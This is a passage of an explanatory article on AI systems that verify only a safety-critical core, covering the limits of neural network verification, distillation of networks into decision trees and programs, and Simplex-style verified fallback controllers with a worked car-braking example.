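# Hybrid AI architectures that verify only the safety-critical components

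## What does it mean to verify only the safety-critical part?

Some AI systems that could do serious damage, such as the controllers of cars and aircraft or software agents with access to real accounts, combine two components. The unverified network is a neural network that does the task, and nobody has proved anything about how it behaves. The checked core is a much smaller component around the network whose only job is to keep the network's mistakes from causing accidents, and engineers have proved mathematically that it does this. The design comes from control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and industrial regulators, and so does most of the evidence about it, even now.

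### Basic terms

A controller is a rule that takes the observed state of a system and returns an action. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Researchers who train controllers by trial and reward call them policies. In the aerospace engineering tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) define a controller as a function u : X → U, from the set X of possible states to the set U of commands the machine can physically carry out. A neural network controller is the same type of function, but training rather than an engineer sets the thousands or millions of numbers (parameters) inside it.

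Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that its mathematical description allows. For a lift, this could mean proving that no order of button presses can start the motor while the doors are open, whereas testing would check the doors only on a limited number of rides. The requirement, written in a formal language, is called the specification. "The lift never moves with its doors open" becomes a specification once "moves" and "open" have exact meanings in terms of motor and sensor states. A lift that satisfies this specification can still be unsafe in ways it doesn't cover, such as falling with its doors shut.

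Most requirements worth proving concern what happens in the world, so the proof also needs an environment model, a mathematical description of how the world responds to actions. A driver's rule of thumb for stopping distances is a simple model of this kind, and it fails on ice. In engineering, the model is usually a differential equation, ẋ = F(x, u), which gives the rate at which the state x changes under the command u, or a step-by-step rule, x⁺ = F(x, u), which gives the next state. Hobbs and colleagues point out that real systems deviate from their models, and that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the system deviates significantly. Engineers can allow for uncertainty in the model, which helps if the allowance is large enough.

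Specifications contain two kinds of requirement: safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The blog post *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates both with traffic lights. Two crossing roads must never have green at the same time (safety), and a red light must eventually turn green (liveness). A monitor that watches the system while it runs can detect a safety violation as soon as both lights are green, but it can never confirm a liveness violation, because however long a light has stayed red, it could still turn green later.

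A checked core has to keep the system in the safe set, the states from which some available control can keep the system within its limits forever. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish these from the states that satisfy the limits now, using the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it breaks no rule at that instant, but no braking can prevent the crash. A core that waited until the system reached the limit would act too late.

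### Three routes to a guarantee

Verifying only the safety-critical part of a system that contains a neural network means leaving the network unverified and proving that a core built around it is correct, so that the guarantee holds whatever the network outputs. An engineer could instead try to prove the desired property of the trained network itself, unmodified. A third approach, full distillation, replaces the whole network with a program, such as a decision tree, that reproduces its behaviour and that verification tools can handle, though the program usually performs somewhat worse.

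Direct verification would be the best of these if it worked for networks of every size, because it would not change the network's performance or add components. It works for more networks than it did a few years ago, and its limits are fairly easy to identify.

### How far direct verification reaches

The leading tools start with a range for each input and push these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to get bounds that contain every possible output. If everything within the bounds is acceptable, the property holds. The bounds are wider than the true range of outputs because the tool encloses each nonlinear neuron between straight lines, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the property is false. The tool then splits the problem into cases, for example one where a certain neuron is active and one where it is not, and tries again on each. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles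 with every neuron it splits. Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable, because network verification is NP-complete and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results of a yearly competition that measures the state of the art. Thirteen tools worked on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), shows that tools of the same general kind also led the year before. Researchers at Stony Brook University produced the second-place tool of 2026 in two months with an AI coding agent, so progress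 on the tools may well speed up.

That 94 per cent is a real achievement, but it applies only to benchmarks that participants voted into the main track, and a typical problem is narrow. The task is to prove that, for one particular image, no change to its pixels below a certain size alters the classification. The proof does not cover any other image. The largest network in the set, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but the one for aircraft collision avoidance, where the property covers whole regions of flight states, has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs.

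The tools also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, and close to a boundary the rounding can change the answer. Ladner and colleagues list a longer-term goal of requiring tools to provide a checkable proof whenever they report that a property is true.

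Verification of large networks is limited partly by hardware. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard implementations keep the network's weights and all the bounding coefficients in a single processor's memory, and they use techniques from large-scale training to spread them across processors. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to language models of up to about two billion parameters, but only one layer at a time, because the tools do not yet scale to a full model. They bounded how closely a simpler, more readable network imitates a layer when someone rewords the input. This bound does not show whether the model would do anything harmful, which is a much larger question.

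Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, explain why verifying a language model from the outside is infeasible. Verifying a property R of a model M means establishing that R(M(w)) holds for every input w in some domain. If the domain is all texts of up to n tokens (the word fragments that such models read), the number of inputs grows as the vocabulary size to the power n. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only query the model must in the worst case try them all. The argument does not apply to verifiers that look inside the network, as the competition tools do. Those verifiers face the scaling problem instead. They also face a problem that more computing power would not solve, because nobody has a formal specification for most of what people want from a language model.

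### Why running time matters

Open-loop verification proves properties of a network in isolation, which is not enough when the network steers a machine. Each action changes the state, which changes the network's next input, so closed-loop verification has to follow the network and the environment model together. One approach, described in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024), is to unroll the loop for a limited time and compute all the states that the system could reach.

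Closed-loop results are much more modest than those in the open-loop competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four tools on twelve closed-loop benchmarks. The controllers had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the time spans ran from 0.4 to 40 seconds. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the tool has to prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four tools proved this in a few seconds of computing time or less. Only one tool succeeded on the benchmark that involves balancing a pole on a cart for ten seconds, and only after the range of starting positions and speeds was shrunk to 40 per cent in each dimension. A spacecraft-docking benchmark again went unsolved, and the set of problems the tools could settle had hardly changed since 2025.

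In the pole-balancing case, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds means 500 rounds. In each round, the tool must enclose the reachable states in a shape slightly larger than the true set, and the excess carries into the next round. Eventually the enclosure grows large enough to overlap the forbidden states, even if the real system never comes near them. Computing for longer therefore cannot produce a proof for unlimited time, which the applications need. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) remark in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of a cruise control cannot depend on the length of the trip.

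There is a way round this for some small networks. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, used it on a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Let c be the concentration in the blood when the network chooses a dose f(c), let C(f(c), t) be what that dose alone adds after a time t, and let C_safe be the upper limit. The network has to satisfy

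c + C(f(c), t) ≤ C_safe, for every c ≤ C_safe and every t.

If it does, the patient is still below the limit when the next dose is due, and by induction the same holds for any number of doses. The added concentration peaks at a time that the researchers can calculate in advance, so the condition reduces to a linear inequality, which a network verifier can check. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, verifies the rest of the argument. The proof depends on a deliberately simplified model of the body and covers only overdosing, so a network that never gave any drug would pass.

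Teuber and colleagues generalise the idea. They start with a control envelope, a rule that lists which actions are permitted in which states and that has already been proved safe for unlimited time. In the cruise-control case, full braking is always permitted, and other accelerations are permitted only under conditions on distance and relative speed. From the envelope they derive a formula that relates state and action, then verify that the network's output satisfies it in every relevant state. The difficulty lies entirely in covering all of those states. The same formula can also be checked while the car is driving, for one state and one proposed action at a time. This check is simple arithmetic, so the size of the network no longer matters.

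### Proving a core instead

Full distillation avoids the limits of direct verification because the verified program is the one that runs. Agarwal and colleagues use a related but weaker method. They approximate a one-layer language model with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with numbers attached to its transitions, which established methods can analyse. Building the automaton requires evaluating the model on all pairs of strings up to a chosen length, so the work again grows exponentially with that length. If the original network stays in service, a proof about the automaton applies to the network only to the extent that evidence shows the two behave alike.

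The hybrid approach does not try to understand the network. Hobbs and colleagues describe the verified core as a function that takes the current state and the desired action and returns the action the machine will carry out, which is the desired one unless that would be unsafe. In their opening example, a human takes the place of the network. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic collision-avoidance system detected the coming impact, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's designers needed a good model of the aircraft but did not need to model the pilot.

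The design has three main forms:

- A fallback controller is a simple, usually verified controller that takes over when the network's action would leave the safe set; the arrangement of network, fallback and switching monitor is known as the Simplex architecture.
- A shield, computed from the specification, blocks or replaces single unsafe actions and otherwise leaves the network in charge.
- A verified monitor checks each proposed action against a condition derived from a safety proof, and rejects it or raises an alarm if the check fails.

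In all of them the proof gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers need not repeat it when they retrain the network, which is the main attraction for very large models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, proposes concentrating formal proof on the parts where correctness can be specified and checked, and putting a monitor and a verified safe controller around the rest. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the core is meant to increase confidence in safety, and that engineers must already have some confidence in the main controller.

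The choice between the hybrid and full distillation depends on how much performance the hybrid saves and which guarantees it gives up. The network keeps its full ability, but each intervention, when the core overrides the network, can interrupt the task. Some of these interruptions are needless because of conservatism, the blocking of actions that would have been safe. The whole of a fully distilled program is open to proof, including, at least in principle, that it completes the task. With a checked core, the proof covers only what the core enforces. It also relies on a trusted base, which includes the sensors, the hardware, the environment model and anything else that must work correctly but that engineers have assumed rather than proved.

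## What is lost in performance when a whole network is replaced by verifiable code?

Full distillation loses whatever the network could do that the program replacing it can't. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that nothing should be lost. If this is right, there is little reason to leave a network unverified and build a checked core around it.

### The argument that conversion costs nothing

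Their argument has three steps:

1. Neural networks are powerful because of how they learn. A network's output changes smoothly as its parameters change, so training can calculate which small adjustments would reduce the error, make them, and repeat. Nothing similar guides a search through Python programs, whose number grows exponentially with their length.
2. This advantage ends when training ends. A trained network is only one way of organising a massively parallel computation, and conventional software can be about as efficient.
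3. Verified software that replicates a trained network should therefore run without a "performance hit".

Tegmark and Omohundro are thinking mainly of computing efficiency, but software that truly replicated a network would also do the task equally well.

A small program can be enough to do a task, yet finding it may require training a network first. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports an early example from cart-pole, a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 200. An older method that trains a decision tree directly on the task reached only 104.3 after 200,000 practice runs, while a tree derived from a trained network scored 200 using a single yes-or-no question.

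A replacement program can be executed, but this helps less than it seems to, because any network is already a program, a long list of multiplications and additions with a few simple functions in between. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) writes small networks out this way in plain Python. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) covers transformers, the type of network behind language models. It proves that any transformer built like the early language model GPT-2 has an exactly equivalent program in a simple language the paper defines, provided that the transformer's normalisation steps are linear. For one small model with four layers, that program has 16,201,616 lines.

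Exact copies like these lose no performance, but they are no easier to verify than the network, because the verifier still has to analyse the same calculation. Kohler and colleagues tested a verifier on small networks and found that its running time grew exponentially with network size.

The argument therefore also assumes that someone can find a program that is both faithful to the network and simple enough to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro treat this as a research problem and suggest that a language model could write the program, or that an AI system could extract the learned algorithm from the trained network. They concede that a system able to turn all of its own knowledge into code might need at least human-level general intelligence. Performance drops when the simple program leaves out something the network uses, and only experiments can show by how much.

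### How distillation works

Most of the experiments use decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, and each path through the tests ends in an action. Trees are easy to verify because every test compares a number with a threshold. If the environment model is also made of linear pieces, the claim that the system never reaches a forbidden state within a given time becomes a set of linear inequalities, which standard solvers can check.

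VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, produces a tree as follows:

1. Run the trained network on the task and record each state together with the network's action.
2. Fit a decision tree to these records with an ordinary tree-fitting method.
3. Let the tree do the task. It makes mistakes, which lead it into states that the network never visited. Record these states and look up what the network would have done in each.
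4. Add the new records to the old ones, fit a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

Without step 3, the tree learns only from states that a competent controller reaches, so its data contains no examples of how to recover from an error. Kohler and colleagues compared training with and without this step on simple control tasks and simulated robots, and the programs performed clearly better when the training data included states reached through their own mistakes.

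VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. Let V(s) be the total reward that the network goes on to collect from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the total if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the loss from taking the worst possible action there. In cart-pole, the weight is small while the pole is upright and large when it is about to fall. For the video game Pong, the weighting cut the smallest tree with a perfect score from 7,967 nodes (questions and leaves) to 769.

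The weighting matters because fidelity, the share of actions on which the program and network agree, can be a poor guide to performance. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which a policy that differs from the best policy at only one step earns nothing. Another policy agrees with the best policy at only one step, yet earns almost the full reward. A program with 98 per cent fidelity can therefore still perform much worse than the network it replaces.

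Distillation can also introduce errors that the network didn't have. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes scored the maximum in all 50 test games, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle would swing back and forth and miss the ball. The network handled that position correctly, though nobody could rule out other faults in it. The researchers added one question to the top of the tree, ran the solver again, and proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. A developer can't easily repair a network this way, so full distillation has an advantage that scores don't measure.

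### How much the programs lose

In the broadest test, Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks from a public collection into about 40,000 simpler policies: linear formulas, decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes, decision trees whose splits combine several variables, and very small networks. On classic control problems such as cart-pole, the simpler policies almost always matched the original network. On simulated robots and Atari games, they performed worse on average.

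The number of variables in the state seems to explain much of the difference. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 variables, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot with 17. None solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180. The type of program with the best balance of simplicity and score also varied by task. It was a small network on a lunar-landing task and a tree on Pong.

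In these results, "solved" means passing a threshold. For HalfCheetah the threshold is a score of 3,000, and a good network can score far higher. The Atari policies, like the Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues, received the positions of objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Such programs replace the part of a network that chooses actions but not the part that processes the image, so a real machine would still need something else, probably another network, to find the objects.

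*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) gives scores on ten tasks for trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The table shows the seven tasks with positive scores and the number of state variables that Kohler and colleagues list for each.

| Task | State variables | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 94 | 94 |
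| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the three tasks with negative scores, the trees scored within two points of the network on two and 33 points lower on the third, a small gap compared with the variation between runs. The trees did much worse only on the two robots with 17 state variables, scoring 56 per cent as much as the network on HalfCheetah and 46 per cent as much on Walker2d. The Walker2d tree's scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 1,061 against the network's 401.

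The tree's better score on LunarLander is weaker evidence for distillation than it seems, because the network it imitated scored only 149, well below the 200 that counts as solving the task. Ringer and Tokic suggest, perhaps correctly, that the network had overfitted, meaning that it had learned quirks specific to its training runs, and that the simpler policy generalised better.

Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the losses on the robots. An older result fits this explanation. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues derived a HalfCheetah tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, only 4 per cent below its network's 4,189. But that network was much weaker than the 2026 one. Even the 2026 tree outscored it, with about a tenth as many leaves as the 2018 tree had nodes, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways. Part of the larger loss in 2026 may reflect how much better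 networks have become at the task, in which case distillation would lose more performance as networks improve.

Better algorithms could recover some of the loss. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, so the losses measured with present methods may be larger than verifiable code requires.

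Making a tree smaller can reduce performance further. Ringer and Tokic gradually cut branches from their trees, measuring the score at each step. On most tasks the score changed little at first and then fell sharply. On LunarLanderContinuous, a tree with 1,024 leaves kept 90 per cent of the network's score, one with 120 leaves kept 59 per cent, and one with 32 leaves kept 78 per cent. Scores varied so much between runs that the apparent recovery at 32 leaves could be due to chance.

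### Verifiable code and readable code

A solver can check a decision tree that is too deep for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can list the rules that lead from a given state to an action in a VIPER tree, but people can't work through the computation themselves when the tree is deep. This hardly matters for a safety proof, which the solver checks, but it matters to an engineer who wants to know whether the specification left something out.

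*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies teams of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. Each drone's network was distilled into a decision tree with about 1,800 to 4,200 questions. The trees are too long for anyone to realistically read in full, but a model checker, a program that tests whether a system meets its specification, could still analyse them. They met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements, and the calculated probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, against a limit of 1 per cent.

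The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9 per cent of actions, but only after the researchers had designed 50 candidate features, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used the raw observations agreed on 78.2 per cent. The analysis also relied on a statistical model of how neighbouring drones behave. The researchers estimated this model from simulations and do not claim that it is conservative.

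Further simulations checked whether the results carried over to the original networks, and the probabilities differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good test evidence, but the model checker's result applies directly only if the operator uses the trees in flight instead of the networks.

### Exact programs from small networks

Distilling a network into trees means accepting some loss from the start. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried instead to recover the exact algorithm a network had learned. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a memory. It trains the smallest network that does a task perfectly, simplifies the network's parameters, and groups the memory's possible contents into a limited number of distinct states. It then searches for short formulas that describe how each input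 changes the state, and writes them as Python.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding two binary numbers or tracking the sum of the last three inputs. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time that worked from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the program was always right in testing, so the successful conversions lost no accuracy that the tests could detect. For the other 30 tasks, MIPS produced no usable program. The benchmark favoured the method, because the researchers had dropped every task that the network could not learn perfectly.

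The method failed on some tasks because the networks stored information as continuous quantities, which it can't sort into distinct states. These included tasks that required finding the most frequent number in a list.

The program for binary addition turned out to be the method that schoolchildren learn, with a carried digit. The researchers then proved by hand, with a verification tool called Dafny, that it adds binary numbers of any length correctly. This comes close to what Tegmark and Omohundro hoped for: a network finds an algorithm, software replaces the network, and a proof covers cases that no test included. (Tegmark is a co-author of both papers.)

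Huang and colleagues have since done something similar with small transformers. They translate a network into an equivalent program, then remove every part that makes little difference to the output. The 16-million-line program for finding the most frequent character in a string shrank to three lines. Among tasks where the network could handle longer inputs than those it had trained on, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed on every task where the network could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues conclude that the networks in those failed cases probably rely on tangled rules of thumb for which no short program exists.

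If that is right, the performance lost in conversion depends on what the network has learned. A network that has learned a clean algorithm has a short equivalent, so replacing it loses little or no performance. If the network instead relies on thousands of overlapping heuristics, a short program would have to leave most of them out. Huang and colleagues count a conversion as successful if the program's output matches the network's on 90 per cent of inputs. That is enough to explain how a network works, but a safety engineer would want to know what happens on the other 10 per cent.

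### What has been extracted from language models

Researchers have replaced only small parts of language models with code. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) focuses on attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier word influences the processing of the current one. The researchers had another language model write short Python programs that predict this influence from the text alone, for about $150. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by as little as 16 per cent on average. Scores on question-answering tests did not fall significantly until the programs had replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads.

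Part of this success comes from replacing heads that contribute little. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, deleting the first quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. The programs did better than deletion only once the replacements reached more important heads. They also reproduce only which tokens a head attends to, while the network still computes what to do with the information. Encouragingly for conversion, the programs fitted larger models better, with an average overlap between predicted and real attention of 69 per cent for GPT-2 and 79 per cent for a Llama model with three billion parameters.

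Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, replaced a different component, the layers that transform each word's internal representation between attention steps. They fitted formulas to all 28 such layers in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, then replaced the layers one after another, starting with those whose replacement did the least damage. The main results cover one to seven replaced layers. Replacing one layer raised perplexity by 0.444 points and made the model 2.4 per cent faster. Replacing four raised perplexity by about three points and made it 9.8 per cent faster. The gain in speed supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that networks have no special advantage in execution. However, the rise in perplexity shows that these formulas did not replicate the layers.

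Most of the loss came from compressing the data before searching for formulas. The search becomes intractable as the number of variables grows, so Tan and colleagues first compressed each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8. When they applied the compression alone and kept the original layer, perplexity was no better than with the formulas, and at most settings the two were nearly identical. Simple formulas may therefore be adequate when there are few variables, and the difficulty is reducing the number of variables without losing information the layer uses.

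Nobody has yet converted a full-size language model into verifiable code, so the resulting loss in performance is unmeasured. It can't be estimated by scaling up the partial results, because both teams replaced the easiest components first, and replacing the rest would presumably reduce performance more. A model with a quarter of its heads replaced is also still mostly a neural network, and no easier to verify as a whole. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that an entire language model could be expressed as a simple program, because its training data are so varied, though it may contain simple programs for particular tasks such as copying text. A hybrid for a small control problem therefore has to be judged against programs that perform about as well as the network, while no such comparison is yet possible for language models.

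## How does a verified fallback controller keep an unverified network safe?

The Simplex architecture keeps a system safe by switching between two controllers. Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the late 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) explains that it was first meant to let engineers test new and complicated controllers on dangerous machines, and update control software while a machine kept running. The design doesn't depend on the type of complicated controller, so that controller can be a neural network.

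The fallback controller is much simpler than the network and often can only stop the machine. At every step, a monitor uses the current state and the network's proposed action to select which controller's command the machine will carry out. It passes on the selected command unchanged, whereas a safety filter would adjust the network's command. In the original design, engineers prove the fallback controller and the monitor correct but do not verify the network.

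The hard part is deciding how late the monitor can leave the switch.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall. Full braking slows it by 8 m/s², so from a speed of v it needs v²/(2 × 8) = v²/16 metres to stop. If the wall is d metres away, the car is in the safe set when

v²/16 ≤ d.

At 30 metres, the highest safe speed is therefore √(16 × 30), or about 21.9 m/s. The car is doing 21 m/s, so it needs 27.6 metres to stop and has 2.4 metres to spare. The network outputs a command to accelerate at 3 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. The table compares this command with two alternatives.

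| Command for the next 0.1 s | Distance left | New speed | Distance needed to stop | Still in the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 27.9 m | 21.3 m/s | 28.4 m | No |
| Hold speed | 27.9 m | 21.0 m/s | 27.6 m | Yes |
| Brake fully | 27.9 m | 20.2 m/s | 25.5 m | Yes |

The monitor rejects the acceleration, and the car brakes immediately. If the car had accelerated first, even full braking afterwards would have ended with it hitting the wall about 2.3 seconds later, at roughly 10 km/h. The wall would still have been almost 28 metres away when the crash became unavoidable, so a monitor that checked only for current violations would have detected no problem at that point.

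While the car brakes fully, the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount, so the 2.4-metre margin stays the same until the car stops. This is why the fallback can stop the car before the wall from anywhere in the safe set.

No manoeuvre can beat full braking for this car, so the fallback can rescue it from every state in the safe set. Most fallbacks are less capable. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call the states from which a particular fallback can keep the system safe the "recoverable region". It is usually only part of the safe set, and the monitor has to switch to the fallback at the edge of that region. The network therefore can't operate in states outside it that a better fallback could have handled, which is one source of conservatism.

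### The proof

Let R be the recoverable region, F the environment model and β(x) the fallback's command in state x. Two facts about R are needed. It contains no forbidden state, and one step of the fallback from any state in R leads to another state in R. In symbols, if x is in R, so is F(x, β(x)). The proof is then a short induction:

1. The system starts in R.
2. Suppose that it is in some state x in R, and the network outputs an action u. If F(x, u) is in R, the machine carries out u, and the next state is in R.
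3. If F(x, u) is not in R, the machine carries out β(x) instead, and the next state is in R because of the second fact.
4. The next state is in R in both cases, so the argument applies again at the next step, and at every step after that. The system never leaves R and never reaches a forbidden state.

The proof uses the network only as the source of u and assumes nothing about u, so it would hold even if the network produced random numbers or an attacker had trained it to crash the car. Unlike most closed-loop proofs about networks, it also has no time limit, because the monitor starts from the newly measured state at each step and looks only one step ahead. The proof does assume that the measurement and the model F are correct.

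Phan and colleagues list several ways to do the one-step check. If the model gives a single next state, the monitor can calculate it. If the model allows for uncertainty, the monitor has to compute the set of all possible next states and check that they all lie in R. A cruder method is to shrink R beforehand by the furthest the state could move in one step, and to switch to the fallback controller whenever the system leaves the smaller region. The monitor then doesn't have to examine the network's action, but it will block many harmless actions.

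### Computing the region in advance or simulating the fallback

One short formula describes the car's recoverable region. Nobody can write such a formula for most machines, so designers must either approximate the region beforehand or test each state as it comes up.

Once the region has been computed, the monitor only has to evaluate a function at run time and check whether the result is positive. Finding that function is harder. The available methods scale badly as the number of state variables grows, and they tend to return a region much smaller than the true one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a damped weight on a spring whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. A standard method proves that an ellipse within this square is safe, but the ellipse covers about 69 per cent of the square, and some of the states outside it are also recoverable.

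The alternative is to simulate the fallback. Before accepting the network's action, the monitor calculates the state it would lead to and simulates the fallback taking over from there. A simulation can only cover a limited time, so it has to end in a state known to be safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of such states a backup set. For a car, it can be standing still in a safe place; for an aeroplane, circling at a safe height; and for a spacecraft, an orbit that never comes too close to its neighbour. If the simulated path stays within the safety limits and ends in the backup set, the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely after the network's action.

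Simulation handles changing surroundings better, because the monitor can use the latest map or obstacle positions without anyone recomputing a region. But its forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go, and a program calculates the path only at separate instants, so it proves nothing about the moments between them. Hobbs and colleagues consider this good enough for most practical purposes, and mention finer time steps or an added safety margin as remedies.

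The two methods also work well together. A larger precomputed backup set allows a shorter simulation. Engineers can do nearly everything in advance for simple machines, but they have to rely more on simulation as machines become more complex.

### Giving control back to the network

After the fallback controller intervenes, a person or an automatic mechanism must decide when the network can take control again. In the original Simplex architecture, according to Phan and colleagues, the network stayed off until a person switched it back on. This is sensible for testing an experimental controller, but impractical for a delivery robot, which would need a technician after every intervention.

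Returning control as soon as the network's action passes the check is just as safe, because the monitor keeps checking, but it can cause rapid switching between the controllers. If the network in the example kept commanding an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car would brake hard for half a second, accelerate for a tenth of a second, and then brake hard almost to a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such chatter wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away.

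Phan and colleagues propose returning control to the network either only if simulating it for a number of steps triggers no new intervention, or once the system is well away from the boundary. They used the second condition for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, which had to reach a target among twelve obstacles. The monitor intervenes if the next step at top speed would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The fallback then brakes, turns the rover in a clear direction and drives on. The network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

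Neural Simplex, the design that Phan and colleagues built around this idea, also retrains the network while the fallback is in control, to make the next intervention less likely. The network keeps producing commands, but the machine doesn't carry them out. A one-step simulation shows where each command would have led, and training heavily penalizes those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region. Training never uses the fallback's commands as examples, because the network would then learn to imitate a controller designed for caution.

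A test with an inverted pendulum supports this choice. Some networks had each unrecoverable action replaced with a safe one during training and learned only from the replacement. They produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that had been penalised for their own unrecoverable actions produced none.

On the rover, the fallback had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave time for about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. Retraining raised the number of runs that reached the target from 865 to 970 and cut the number with an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8. Ordinary training on three million more samples helped less, probably because the fallback intervenes where the network is weak. The network did not improve steadily, though, and after 20,000 updates its average reward was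 lower than at the start. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the results don't show how the rover would perform in unfamiliar surroundings.

Phan and colleagues' second case is an artificial pancreas, a pump that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The fallback can only switch the pump off, because insulin can't be removed from the body once it has been given. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback while blood sugar is still normal if the insulin already given would later push it too low. They deliberately used a poorly trained network, and in simulation the fallback had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and none of the remaining 9,600. The monitor guards only against low blood sugar, so avoiding high blood sugar still depends on the network.

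The safety proof holds with or without retraining, but retraining is not guaranteed to improve the network. Phan and colleagues left statistical bounds on the improvement for future work.

### Checking plans instead of proving the fallback

Building a fallback that engineers can prove safe is often the hardest part of a Simplex design. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that standard methods can produce a fallback and a switching rule when the machine's equations and limits are linear, but that no direct method exists otherwise. Many controllers that work well in practice are also too complicated to verify. Black-Box Simplex lets engineers use one of these as the fallback without proving anything about it. Each step works as follows:

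1. The network outputs an action.
2. The fallback turns the action into a plan, which begins with the network's action and continues with commands meant to bring the system to lasting safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the system would stay within its limits for ever, the new plan replaces the one in storage. If not, the monitor discards it.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the rest stays in storage for the next step.

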